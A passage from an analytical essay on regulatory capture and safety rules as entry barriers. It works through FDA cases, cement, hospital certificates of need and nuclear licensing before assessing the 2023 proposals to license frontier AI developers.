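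Drug approval has also involved outright corruption. In the late 1980s Mylan, a generic-drug company, suspected that FDA staff were favouring its competitors. It hired private detectives and took what they found to Congress. In 1989 FDA employees pleaded guilty to accepting illegal payments from generic companies whose applications they handled. Investigators also found that some companies had submitted the brand-name drug as their own in tests meant to show that their copies matched it. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that lets the FDA bar offenders from the industry. The companies were buying an advantage over one another, so the case shows how valuable an earlier place in the review queue can be, but not that the industry as a whole controlled the agency.

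The approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is harder to classify. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. After further analysis, it argued that patients on a high dose in one of them had declined more slowly. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted on whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, on the grounds that it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, which was "reasonably likely" to help patients. Three advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year, and Medicare restricted coverage mostly to patients in trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

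Staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had not kept proper records of all their contacts. This is fairly good evidence of influence. But patient groups had also campaigned for the drug, and Carpenter's model predicts haste in cases like this one, where the disease was very common, families were organised and no existing treatment slowed it. Patients and Biogen both pressed for approval, and the record doesn't show how much each influenced the decision.

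Many officials later work for the companies they regulated. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced FDA reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency went on to work or consult for the industry. A reviewer who hopes for such a job might avoid offending a future employer. But a specialist in drug trials has few other places to work, and Bien and Prasad did not examine whether the reviewers who left had been more lenient. Prasad later became the FDA's chief medical officer and played a central part in the voucher programme described below.

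### How a brand-name company can delay a generic

A generic company does not have to repeat the original trials. Since 1984 it has mainly had to show that its copy delivers the same drug to the body in the same way. The maker of the original can lose most of its sales within months of a generic's approval, so even a short delay may be worth many millions of dollars.

A company can seek a delay by filing a citizen petition, which anyone may use to ask the FDA to take or refuse an action. Brand-name companies have used petitions to ask for extra tests of generics, often shortly before the FDA was due to approve one. The petition has to raise a scientific or legal objection, whereas an established trucker could simply tell the ICC that it already provided the service. But a weak objection may work nearly as well as a good one if the FDA delays approval of the generic while it prepares an answer.

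ViroPharma, which made the antibiotic Vancocin, sent the FDA 43 submissions and brought three court cases between 2006 and 2012, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The FDA rejected its petition and approved generics in April 2012. The Commission sued in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because ViroPharma's conduct had ended years earlier and the Commission could not show that the company was about to repeat it.

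Congress had already limited the tactic in 2007. The FDA may now delay a generic because of a petition only if protecting public health requires it, and it must answer the petition within 150 days (180 before 2012). Petitioners must certify when they learned of the facts they rely on. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA rejected 92 percent of the petitions it decided under this law between 2011 and 2015. The high rate suggests that most had little merit, though rejected petitions can still take up reviewers' time. The FDA has told Congress that petitions now delay few approvals. Brand-name companies can delay a generic more effectively by suing the applicant for patent infringement, which can hold up approval for as long as 30 months.

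### Priority vouchers and political discretion

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a programme that gave the agency's leaders much more power over which companies got a quick decision. When a company holds a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher for a named drug, the FDA aims to review that drug in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug can qualify by addressing a health crisis or an unmet need or by being an innovative treatment. It can also qualify for reasons unrelated to how well it works, either because it will be affordable or because the company will make it in the United States.

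Congress created the FDA's older programmes for speeding up reviews, and the agency wrote regulations for them. To apply to the new voucher programme, a company sends a statement of up to 350 words, according to Perrone's (2026) Associated Press article *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. Four of the first nine recipients told lawmakers that they had not applied, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Lawmakers raise concerns over FDA drug voucher program*. David Ridley, an economist who helped devise an older kind of voucher that companies can sell to one another, said the new programme "requires the government to pick winners", BioCentury reports in *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory*.

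Makary put the market value of a quick review at about $500 million. In remarks quoted in pharmaphorum's *Trump, Pfizer announce MFN deal; Lilly, others to come*, he said that companies could move to the front of the line by meeting one of the president's priorities, such as building factories in the United States or bringing their American prices into line with those abroad. Several vouchers did coincide with agreements of this kind:

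- EMD Serono's fertility drug Pergoveris received one on the day the company announced its agreement with the White House (Fierce Biotech's *Lawmakers probe FDA's new priority voucher program* gives the timing).
- Eli Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron and Novo Nordisk's Wegovy received theirs on the day of the two companies' price agreements, as Fierce Healthcare's *Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk strike deals with White House* reported.
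- Merck was among nine companies in White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Largest Developments to Date* (2025), a list of price agreements from December 2025. Its cholesterol drug enlicitide received a voucher the same month, according to GRIP's *FDA continues to award national priority drug vouchers*.

Officials were open about the connection. Lower prices were one of the programme's published criteria, so giving a voucher to a company that cut its prices was within the programme's terms. But the criteria don't set a minimum price cut or a rule for choosing between a cheap drug and an innovative one, so a company that fails to get a voucher can't show that it deserved one. Frank Pallone and Bernie Sanders, the ranking minority members of the House and Senate committees overseeing the FDA, warned that the programme would "enable corruption" by rewarding the president's allies,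 as quoted in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

The programme also changed who decided on approval. The FDA says that its review teams still make independent recommendations, that the usual centre makes the final decision and that voucher drugs must meet the same legal standards as others. Perrone's sources described a committee of senior officials voting without the staff who had reviewed the drug. The head of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh, and then the principal deputy commissioner, Sara Brenner, declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, asked Makary to confirm or deny that the FDA had not named everyone involved or published their required ethics disclosures (Auchincloss 2026). *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization,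 Pazdur Says* (Sutter 2026) reports that Richard Pazdur, who briefly succeeded Tidmarsh, said the barrier between political appointees and drug reviews had been breached.

Lilly used its voucher to press the FDA to cut the 60-day check of its application to one week, and they settled on two weeks. One person involved in the review told Perrone that data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing and that a senior official had said staff could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. This is a single anonymous account, and the health department would not discuss the details.

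Other reviews went better. Johnson & Johnson received a voucher for a combination of two myeloma drugs that had cut deaths by 54 percent in a large trial. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* treats the combination's approval as a clear success. The FDA also delayed two voucher drugs, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death, so a voucher did not guarantee approval.

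This is hard to call industry capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires the industry to have brought the change about, and the government seems to have initiated the programme as a whole. The companies gained, but the administration chose the priorities and got lower prices and new factories in return, and some recipients had not asked for anything. Other companies could still be harmed in much the same way as under capture. About a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year, so hurried work on a favoured drug may well have taken reviewers away from other drugs.

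The FDA has awarded no vouchers under the programme since Makary left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. By then 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 of them had won approval (McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Career scientists again control the timing of the remaining reviews. The FDA still has no permanent commissioner, because the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, later in November (Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Since Congress never wrote the programme into law, the next commissioner could end it or revive it with different priorities.

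## When the cost of safety rules keeps competitors out

The most serious objection to treating safety certification as different from an entry licence is that a test that costs more than a newcomer can raise excludes it as surely as a refused licence would. The FDA doesn't ask whether patients need another drug, but a start-up that can't pay for the trials still can't enter the market, and no incumbent has to argue at a hearing that the market is full. Incumbents that can influence what the test involves may therefore not need entry licences to keep competitors out.

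### How a firm can gain from a rule it must also obey

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a firm can harm a competitor. In predatory pricing, the firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up, and hopes to recover the money later. A large firm loses money faster than its small victim because it sells more. The firm can instead make the rival's production more expensive. The rival then produces less, prices rise, and the first firm gains immediately, even if nobody leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

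Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that accept the market price. If a rule raises everyone's costs, the dominant firm gains when the price rises by more than its own average cost. At constant output, and if the rule doesn't change what customers want, the price rises by:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ))

ΔMC is the increase in a small firm's cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly small firms expand their output. Suppose the rule adds $10 a unit to the small firms' costs, σ is 0.6, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2. The price then rises by about $6.15, so the dominant firm profits from the rule if its own average cost rises by less than that. If ε is 4 instead, because customers can easily switch to other products, the price rises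 by only about $1.67.

A one-off safety test doesn't fit this formula because it doesn't raise the cost of producing another unit. It helps the dominant firm only if it makes some rivals leave or keeps them from entering. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that theorists have mostly studied variable costs.

Industries have used rules in this way. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, give the example of the American "butter bloc", which backed rules against margarine. From 1886 to 1950 the federal government heavily taxed margarine that producers had coloured. Some restaurants that served margarine had to announce it on signs with letters at least two inches high, which was larger than necessary to inform any diners who wanted to know.

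### A $10 million test

In this hypothetical example, two firms must each pay for a $10 million safety test every year, and each would otherwise keep 10 percent of its revenue as profit.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Test as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 20% |
| Profit before the test | $500 million | $5 million |
| Profit after the test | $490 million | −$5 million |

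The test would barely affect the large firm, while the small one would have to close, raise its prices or find an investor. Comparing the test's cost with a single year's revenue would exaggerate the burden if the test happened only once. Many drug start-ups have no revenue and still pay for trials, because investors expect large profits later. But a small firm has to persuade investors, whereas a large one can pay from its own earnings.

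The government could exempt firms with revenue below, say, $100 million. This would remove the small firm's burden completely but create a problem for firms close to the limit. A firm with revenue of $99 million would make $9.9 million. If its revenue grew to $101 million, it would have to pay for the test and would make only $100,000. Its revenue would have to reach $199 million before it made $9.9 million again. Some firms would respond by staying small or splitting in two.

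Phasing in the cost would avoid this. A firm could pay 5 cents for every dollar of revenue above $100 million, up to the full $10 million at $300 million. Growth would then always increase its profit. Somebody else would have to pay the rest of the bill, but the government could require every firm to take the test, even those below the limit.

That matters because a small firm's product can be as dangerous as a large firm's. An exemption makes most sense when the possible harm grows with the size of the business, as it often does with pollution. It makes less sense for a new drug or an aircraft. (Several AI bills also have thresholds, based on training computation, revenue or both.)

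Lax enforcement can unofficially exempt small plants from environmental rules. The Cato Institute's *How large small plants fare under environmental regulation* considers the possibility that small plants benefit from the rules if inspectors visit them less often and check them less carefully, and weighs it against large plants' advantage in complying.

### Evidence from factories and cement plants

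Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked for gains of this kind in American manufacturing between 1974 and 1978. They studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They expected large, unionised firms in the Northeast and Midwest to benefit at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. Large firms could spread compliance costs over more output. OSHA also inspected small and non-union firms more intensively relative to their number of workers, and the EPA set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones.

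On average, regulation reduced profits. But wages rose with regulation in industries that had large plants, strong unions and northern locations, and fell in industries with the opposite features. Profits followed a similar pattern for unions and location, but plant size affected them much less. For an industry with average unionisation and location, the estimated effect on profits was negative at every plant size the study reports.

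These results suggest that some workers gained from regulation, but they are weak evidence that the owners of large firms did. Bartel and Thomas thought workers might have captured most of the gain, and admitted that their profit data were poor. They also used industry averages, so they never observed one firm losing business to another.

One case they cited in support was OSHA's limit on cotton dust in textile mills. An earlier study by Maloney and McCormick had found that larger cotton firms benefited from the limit. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, examined share prices around the main events in the rule's history and found no such advantage. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, although no single event had a clear effect. The rule required better ventilation and forced some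 older mills to close. Foreign competition would probably have closed them anyway, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, a page sympathetic to the rule.

The evidence on cement is stronger. Cement is expensive to transport, so most regions have only a few producers and a new plant can affect prices substantially. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every large polluter to obtain an operating permit. A company building a new plant also had to pay for an environmental certification, which industry sources said cost $5 million to $10 million. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, counted 15 new entries from 1980 until the amendments and four from then up to 1999.

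Ryan then built a model of how cement companies decide to enter, expand and close. In a simulated market with two established firms, the higher cost of entry raised the larger firm's long-run profits by about $33 million, or 6 percent. Buyers lost about $63 million. Existing plants had to pay perhaps $5 million to $10 million for their own permits, so a large incumbent could gain overall, even though an ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have shown it losing money.

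The estimate of the incumbent's gain is imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. Ryan also inferred the cost of entry from how seldom companies entered. The estimated increase, roughly $40 million a plant, is several times the reported price of certification, so it may include some of the effect of other changes. Ryan did not try to measure the benefits of cleaner air. Even so, the study makes the objection hard to dismiss. Established producers could gain from the EPA's rules even if the agency never considered whether a region had enough cement.

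### Hospitals that must prove they are needed

Many American states apply a version of the old airline test to health care. A company that wants to open a hospital, add beds or buy certain equipment must first obtain a certificate of need. A state agency decides whether the community needs the service or whether it might go unused, according to NCSL's *Repeal or retool: states assess certificate of need laws*. Mitchell's *Certificate of Need*, a critical account that compares the system to central planning, reports that some states also require certificates for birthing centres and urgent care clinics.

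Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*, trace these laws to one passed in New York in 1964. Health costs were rising fast, and supporters thought hospitals were building facilities they did not need. A federal law signed in 1975 threatened to withhold money from states without a certificate-of-need programme, and within four years all but three states had one. Congress repealed the federal law in 1986, but 35 states and Washington, D.C., still require certificates.

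Courtemanche and Garuccio examined 38 states, including a few with similar controls under other names, and found that competitors can intervene in 32 of them. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. One consulting firm in North Carolina charged at least $27,000 to help a hospital with an application and hearing, and up to $300,000 for appeals. An incumbent can therefore make entry expensive even if it eventually loses.

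The laws seem to keep competitors out. Most studies find fewer facilities and more procedures at each hospital. However, there is little evidence that prices or profits are higher, perhaps because the laws also stop existing hospitals from expanding. Hospitals also can't raise prices freely, since they have to negotiate with insurers and accept the government's fees for many patients. The regulated airlines were similarly protected from new competitors but didn't become very profitable.

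Most studies of operations that only hospitals perform find that certificate laws have no effect on quality or harm it, while most estimates for outpatient surgery and hospice care are favourable. The favourable results may arise because certificate reviewers catch applicants with poor emergency plans, which a state could also do through a safety licence open to anyone who qualified. All of these findings are uncertain because states with certificate laws differ from other states in many ways. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, although many of the findings are unfavourable to the laws.

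Supporters now argue that certificates protect hospitals that treat poor patients at a loss. The CAB made a similar argument about airlines' "lean routes". HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature took a more direct approach in April 2026, voting to replace the certificate requirement for most acute care hospitals in 2030 with a licence that obliges them to treat Medicaid patients. Nearly half of the states with certificate laws have told the federal government that they plan to loosen or abolish those laws.

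### Nuclear plants that nobody built

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is responsible for safety. As *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes, a company needs a construction permit and an operating licence. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. Rivals can't block a reactor by complaining that they would lose sales. Yet American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for about 30 years.

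Safety regulation was one cause of the decline in US reactor construction. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed new requirements on reactors already under construction, and redesigning a half-built plant is very expensive. But orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made long projects costly, and natural gas later became a cheap alternative.

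The newer projects also suggest that getting a licence was not the main obstacle. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. The South Carolina utilities abandoned theirs in 2017. The NRC also licensed several other reactors that utilities chose not to build. Safety requirements still contributed to construction costs, and economists disagree about how much.

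If the industry wanted these rules to protect it from competitors, they worked poorly. Westinghouse, which designed all four reactors, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Owners of older reactors gained little from the shortage of new ones because they still had to compete with coal and gas.

A high fixed cost protects incumbents best when they don't have to pay it, or paid much less years ago. Established cement companies already had their plants, so only newcomers and companies building new plants paid for the extra certification. Reactor makers, by contrast, had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission again for every plant they hoped to sell.

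| Question | Hospital certificate of need | Nuclear licence |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need or safety? | Need, sometimes with a check on quality | Safety, though many states separately ask whether customers need the plant |
| May rivals object that they would lose business? | They can intervene in most states | Lost business is no ground for refusal |
| Are numbers, prices, territory or output fixed? | Beds, equipment and services, but usually not prices | The NRC sets no limit on the number of plants |
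| Does the permission attach to a firm, a product or an activity? | A particular project | A particular plant and its operator |
| Is the standard published, so that whoever meets it is entitled to permission? | Some states publish estimates of need, but an applicant can't create need | Published, but the NRC changed it during construction |

Someone using the first two questions would correctly classify the hospital certificate as an entry licence, even though it applies to health care, and the NRC as a safety regulator, but would not have predicted how few reactors companies built. The nuclear case shows that the fifth question should also cover whether a published standard stays the same, because the standard is of limited use to an applicant who has to rebuild when it changes.

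### Starting a business in 85 countries

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) contains the best-known international evidence on barriers to new firms. It counts the official steps needed to start an ordinary business in the largest city of each of 85 countries in 1999. Canada required two steps and the Dominican Republic 21. On average, starting a business took about 10 steps and 47 working days, and cost 47 percent of a year's income per person. In France an entrepreneur needed proof of a clean criminal record and, to work from home, the mayor's permission.

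Djankov and colleagues found that countries with more of these steps did not have better products or less pollution, which is evidence against the view that the steps protected the public. These countries did have more corruption and larger unofficial economies. Less democratic governments tended to require more steps, even after allowing for income. The researchers concluded that officials often created the steps to collect bribes. They found less support for Stigler's view that industries were the main beneficiaries, since listed companies were no more profitable in heavily regulated countries, though the profit data were crude.

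The study hardly covers safety rules, though critics of regulation sometimes cite it against them. The researchers chose a business exempt from industry-specific rules. Of the 10.48 steps required in the average country, 0.34 concerned health and safety and 0.14 the environment. The results are a good reason to doubt general paperwork for new companies, but they don't show whether drug trials or aircraft tests are worth their cost. They are also correlations, and weak courts may lead to both more corruption and more paperwork.

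### Why a high cost is not proof of capture

A safety rule may exclude a firm because the firm can't afford to make its product safe. Without the rule, its customers or neighbours would suffer injuries or pollution. Salop and Scheffman accepted that consumers can gain from a rule that raises prices if it also makes the product more valuable to them. A rule that keeps out many firms is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

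The benefits still have to be shown, and in OSHA's case they look small. *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (Bartel and Thomas, 1982) estimated that 10 percent more inspections would reduce lost workdays by about 0.4 percent. *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity* (Gray, 1986) found no significant effect on injuries. A rule with benefits this small could be bad even if no company had lobbied for it.

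Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires that the industry deliberately brought about the rule. But industries have often opposed these rules. The textile manufacturers' association fought the cotton dust rule up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1981. Cement producers gained from the extra cost of new plants, but their trade association legally challenged the emissions limits that came with the same law. As Peltzman noted, opposition doesn't rule out later influence. An established firm lobbying for a test that cost more than safety required would be better evidence of capture, especially if the firm also asked to exempt its own existing products.

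## Proposals to license the companies that build frontier AI

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how the government should regulate AI. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, two months earlier. Critics soon described the request as regulatory capture because a leading company was asking for controls that would apply to newcomers as well as itself.

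### What the proposals asked for

At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Christina Montgomery of IBM thought some tools might need a licence but opposed creating a new agency.

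Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". This wording covered two very different systems, because a registration rule need not let anyone refuse an applicant. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to write and update the safety standards.

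Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* later that month. The paper proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs and test their models before release. Data centre operators would have to meet security requirements. Microsoft runs many such data centres, so it would have had to comply, but it could have afforded this more easily than a small cloud company.

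In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework also covered some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It called for strict conflict-of-interest rules to protect the oversight body from capture.

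Support for licensing also came from outside the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the youth group Encode Justice, backed a tiered federal licence similar to the senators' proposal. Neither group stood to gain customers from licensing, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as merely a scheme to protect OpenAI and Microsoft, though incumbents can benefit from a rule even if its other supporters have no commercial interest in it.

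The most detailed discussion came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 listed contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They described two possible licences:

- A deployment licence would let a company release a model widely if it "demonstrated compliance with a specified set of safety standards".
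- A development licence would apply earlier, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. The company might have to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before starting a training run.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could be too burdensome.

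### What the proposals left open

The five questions used earlier for aircraft and airline routes give similar results for all four proposals.

| Question | Altman | Microsoft | Blumenthal and Hawley | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need or safety? | Safety | Safety and security | Safety | Safety |
| May rivals object that they would lose business? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
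| Are numbers, prices, territory or output fixed? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Does the permission attach to a firm, a product or an activity? | Any "effort" above a threshold | Models and data centres | Mainly companies | A firm or an activity |
| Is the standard published, so that whoever meets it is entitled to permission? | Not yet written | Not yet written | Broad headings only | Not yet written |

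None of the proposals would have required applicants to show that the public needed another AI model, limited the number of developers, or controlled their prices. In these respects they were much closer to safety certification than to an airline route certificate. But they were outlines, and a regulator could have used the gaps in them to protect incumbents.

For example, Congress might have told the agency to grant licences "in the public interest". Officials could then have refused a competent applicant by arguing that another developer would intensify the race to build powerful models, or give thieves one more company to steal them from. This safety argument would have the same effect as a finding that the market had enough suppliers. The risk is greater in AI than in aviation, because few people would argue that a well-designed aircraft becomes dangerous when another manufacturer enters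 the market.

Rivals might have been able to take part in the licensing process even if a proposal did not mention them. A competitor could have raised doubts about an applicant's safety tests, as brand-name drug companies petition the FDA about generics. Without a deadline, the agency could also have left an application undecided while the applicant's model became obsolete.

Another gap was the treatment of companies that were already operating. If Congress had licensed them automatically, as it did with airlines in 1938, only newcomers would have had to pass the full test. If the agency had based its standards on the leading companies' methods, a newcomer with a different but equally safe approach might have struggled to qualify.

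### The critics' objections

A few weeks after the hearing, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that falling costs would make them increasingly hard to catch. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that someone could train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for less than $1 million. Training it took 384 processors 60 days, which would have cost about $0.8 million to $2.3 million at the hourly cloud prices they cite, though bulk buyers usually pay less.

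They also argued that licensing would leave only a few companies able to build the best models. If thousands of products relied on the same model, a single security flaw could affect them all. Employers using the same hiring tool might all reject the same applicant.

These two objections partly conflict, because a licence won't give its holders much of a monopoly if anyone can cheaply build a model in secret. Both could still be partly true, since a licence might deter a law-abiding start-up but not a criminal. But the argument about cost applies best to models of a fixed capability. The most advanced models can remain expensive even as last year's become cheap, so a licence could cover a few leading developers for some time, though it would do less about older models that were still dangerous.

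Kapoor and Narayanan said that lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". But lobbying alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, and Congress never adopted the licences that Altman requested.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, draws on that experience to object to licensing AI companies in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He calls a licence "an act of exclusion". The FCC oversees more than three million radio-frequency licences. In his account, broadcasters persuaded the government to weaken or abandon the public duties attached to their licences, while keeping the protection from competitors.

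The comparison with radio is only partly convincing. The FCC has to limit the number of stations on a frequency because they would interfere with one another. Wheeler acknowledges that AI models are not scarce in this way, and he uses the point to argue that licensing would be impractical. He compares developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, to pirate radio stations. His account of the weakened duties is more relevant, because a company might also lobby for easier safety conditions once it had an AI licence.

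Wheeler instead proposed a new agency that would set standards for everyone. He pointed to the FCC's rules for devices that emit radio signals, which applied even to a talking Elmo toy. The manufacturer had to keep the signal within limits but could design the toy as it liked. Such rules are a form of safety certification, so he disagreed with Altman more about whom a regulator should cover, and whether they should need permission to operate, than about whether to have one.

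In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, policy analysts who favour light regulation of technology, opposed both a licensing agency and approval like the FDA's for drugs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* criticised proposals for licences and new agencies for lacking detail and evidence. It compared the danger to occupational licensing, which makes some trades harder to enter. The institute wanted lawmakers to prove that a problem existed and compare several solutions before choosing one.

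Guha and colleagues (2024), a group mostly from Stanford, worried more about whether a licence would work. They compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and warned that AI rules often fail to match the harms they are meant to prevent. An earlier policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), noted that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" have no obvious definition a regulator could apply, and warned that a single AI agency could duplicate or contradict the work of existing ones. The brief favoured reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials learn about the risks without a large new staff.

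Neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor Wheeler mentions the CAB or the ICC. Both agencies could reject a competent applicant to protect existing companies' business, so they would be a poor comparison for the 2023 proposals as written. They would be a fair warning about an AI law that let the agency refuse a license for reasons unrelated to the applicant's safety. Graham's comparison with nuclear power is closer, but the long gap in American reactor orders should worry supporters of licensing too.

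### How the proposers answered

Supporters of licensing had anticipated some of these objections. On May 22, 2023, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect and restrict systems above a certain level of capability, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. In the same statement, it said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant threshold without licences or audits.

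This would have protected most small developers, but not a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI. Such a company would have had to cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. An open developer would also have been unable to meet any licence condition that required it to withdraw a model or monitor its use, because it can't reliably do either once people have downloaded the model.

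Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the government could subsidise compliance costs for smaller organisations. They also accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. To reduce the risk of capture, they proposed consulting a wide range of groups, relying on independent experts, rotating staff and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. These measures would help against improper influence, but they would not reduce the cost of an expensive test.

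### Constitutional limits on a licence

An AI licence would probably face a legal challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They doubt that courts would protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But text that people produce with a model would probably count as their own speech. The Supreme Court has not settled these questions.

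If a court did treat a model as speech, a licence to release it would be a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a licence would need:

- clear standards for granting or refusing it;
- a prompt decision;
- the right to challenge a refusal in court;
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

The CAB's vague test of need and long delays would have failed the first two safeguards. The First Amendment might therefore prevent the government from turning an AI safety licence into an old-fashioned entry licence. However, the safeguards would not be necessary if a court decided that the law regulated only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content.

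A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making biological weapons, would face a stricter test. The government would need a compelling reason and could not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a similar argument could justify restrictions on models that help people make biological weapons.

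They suggest basing the tests on existing company policies, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to help persuade a court that the restriction is narrow. That might help in court, but the incumbents' own policies would then be the starting point for testing their competitors.

Congress would also have to create the licensing power explicitly. The Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide questions of major economic or political importance. No existing agency has a general power to license AI models. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act instead, but that law is mainly a way to secure supplies for national defence.

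The normal rulemaking process could be too slow for AI. White House officials can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major proposal, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these reviews and from public comment. That would help the agency keep up with new models, but outsiders would lose a chance to object to standards that favoured established companies.

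A company would probably be entitled to a hearing before losing its licence, except in an emergency. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should expire unless renewed, so that companies do not acquire a permanent right to them. Expiry would make the licences less like the operating rights that truckers bought and sold. But frequent renewals would give officials repeated opportunities to pressure a company, which makes a published standard more important.

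Singling out one developer without a rational reason could violate the guarantee of equal protection. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to pursue such a claim because her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from her for a water connection but only 15 feet from her neighbours. An agency could defend itself by recording how each refused applicant failed the standard. Mark and Scher leave open whether a company could demand compensation if the government blocked the release of its model.

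### Registration instead of a licence

None of the 2023 licensing proposals became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but not to get a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

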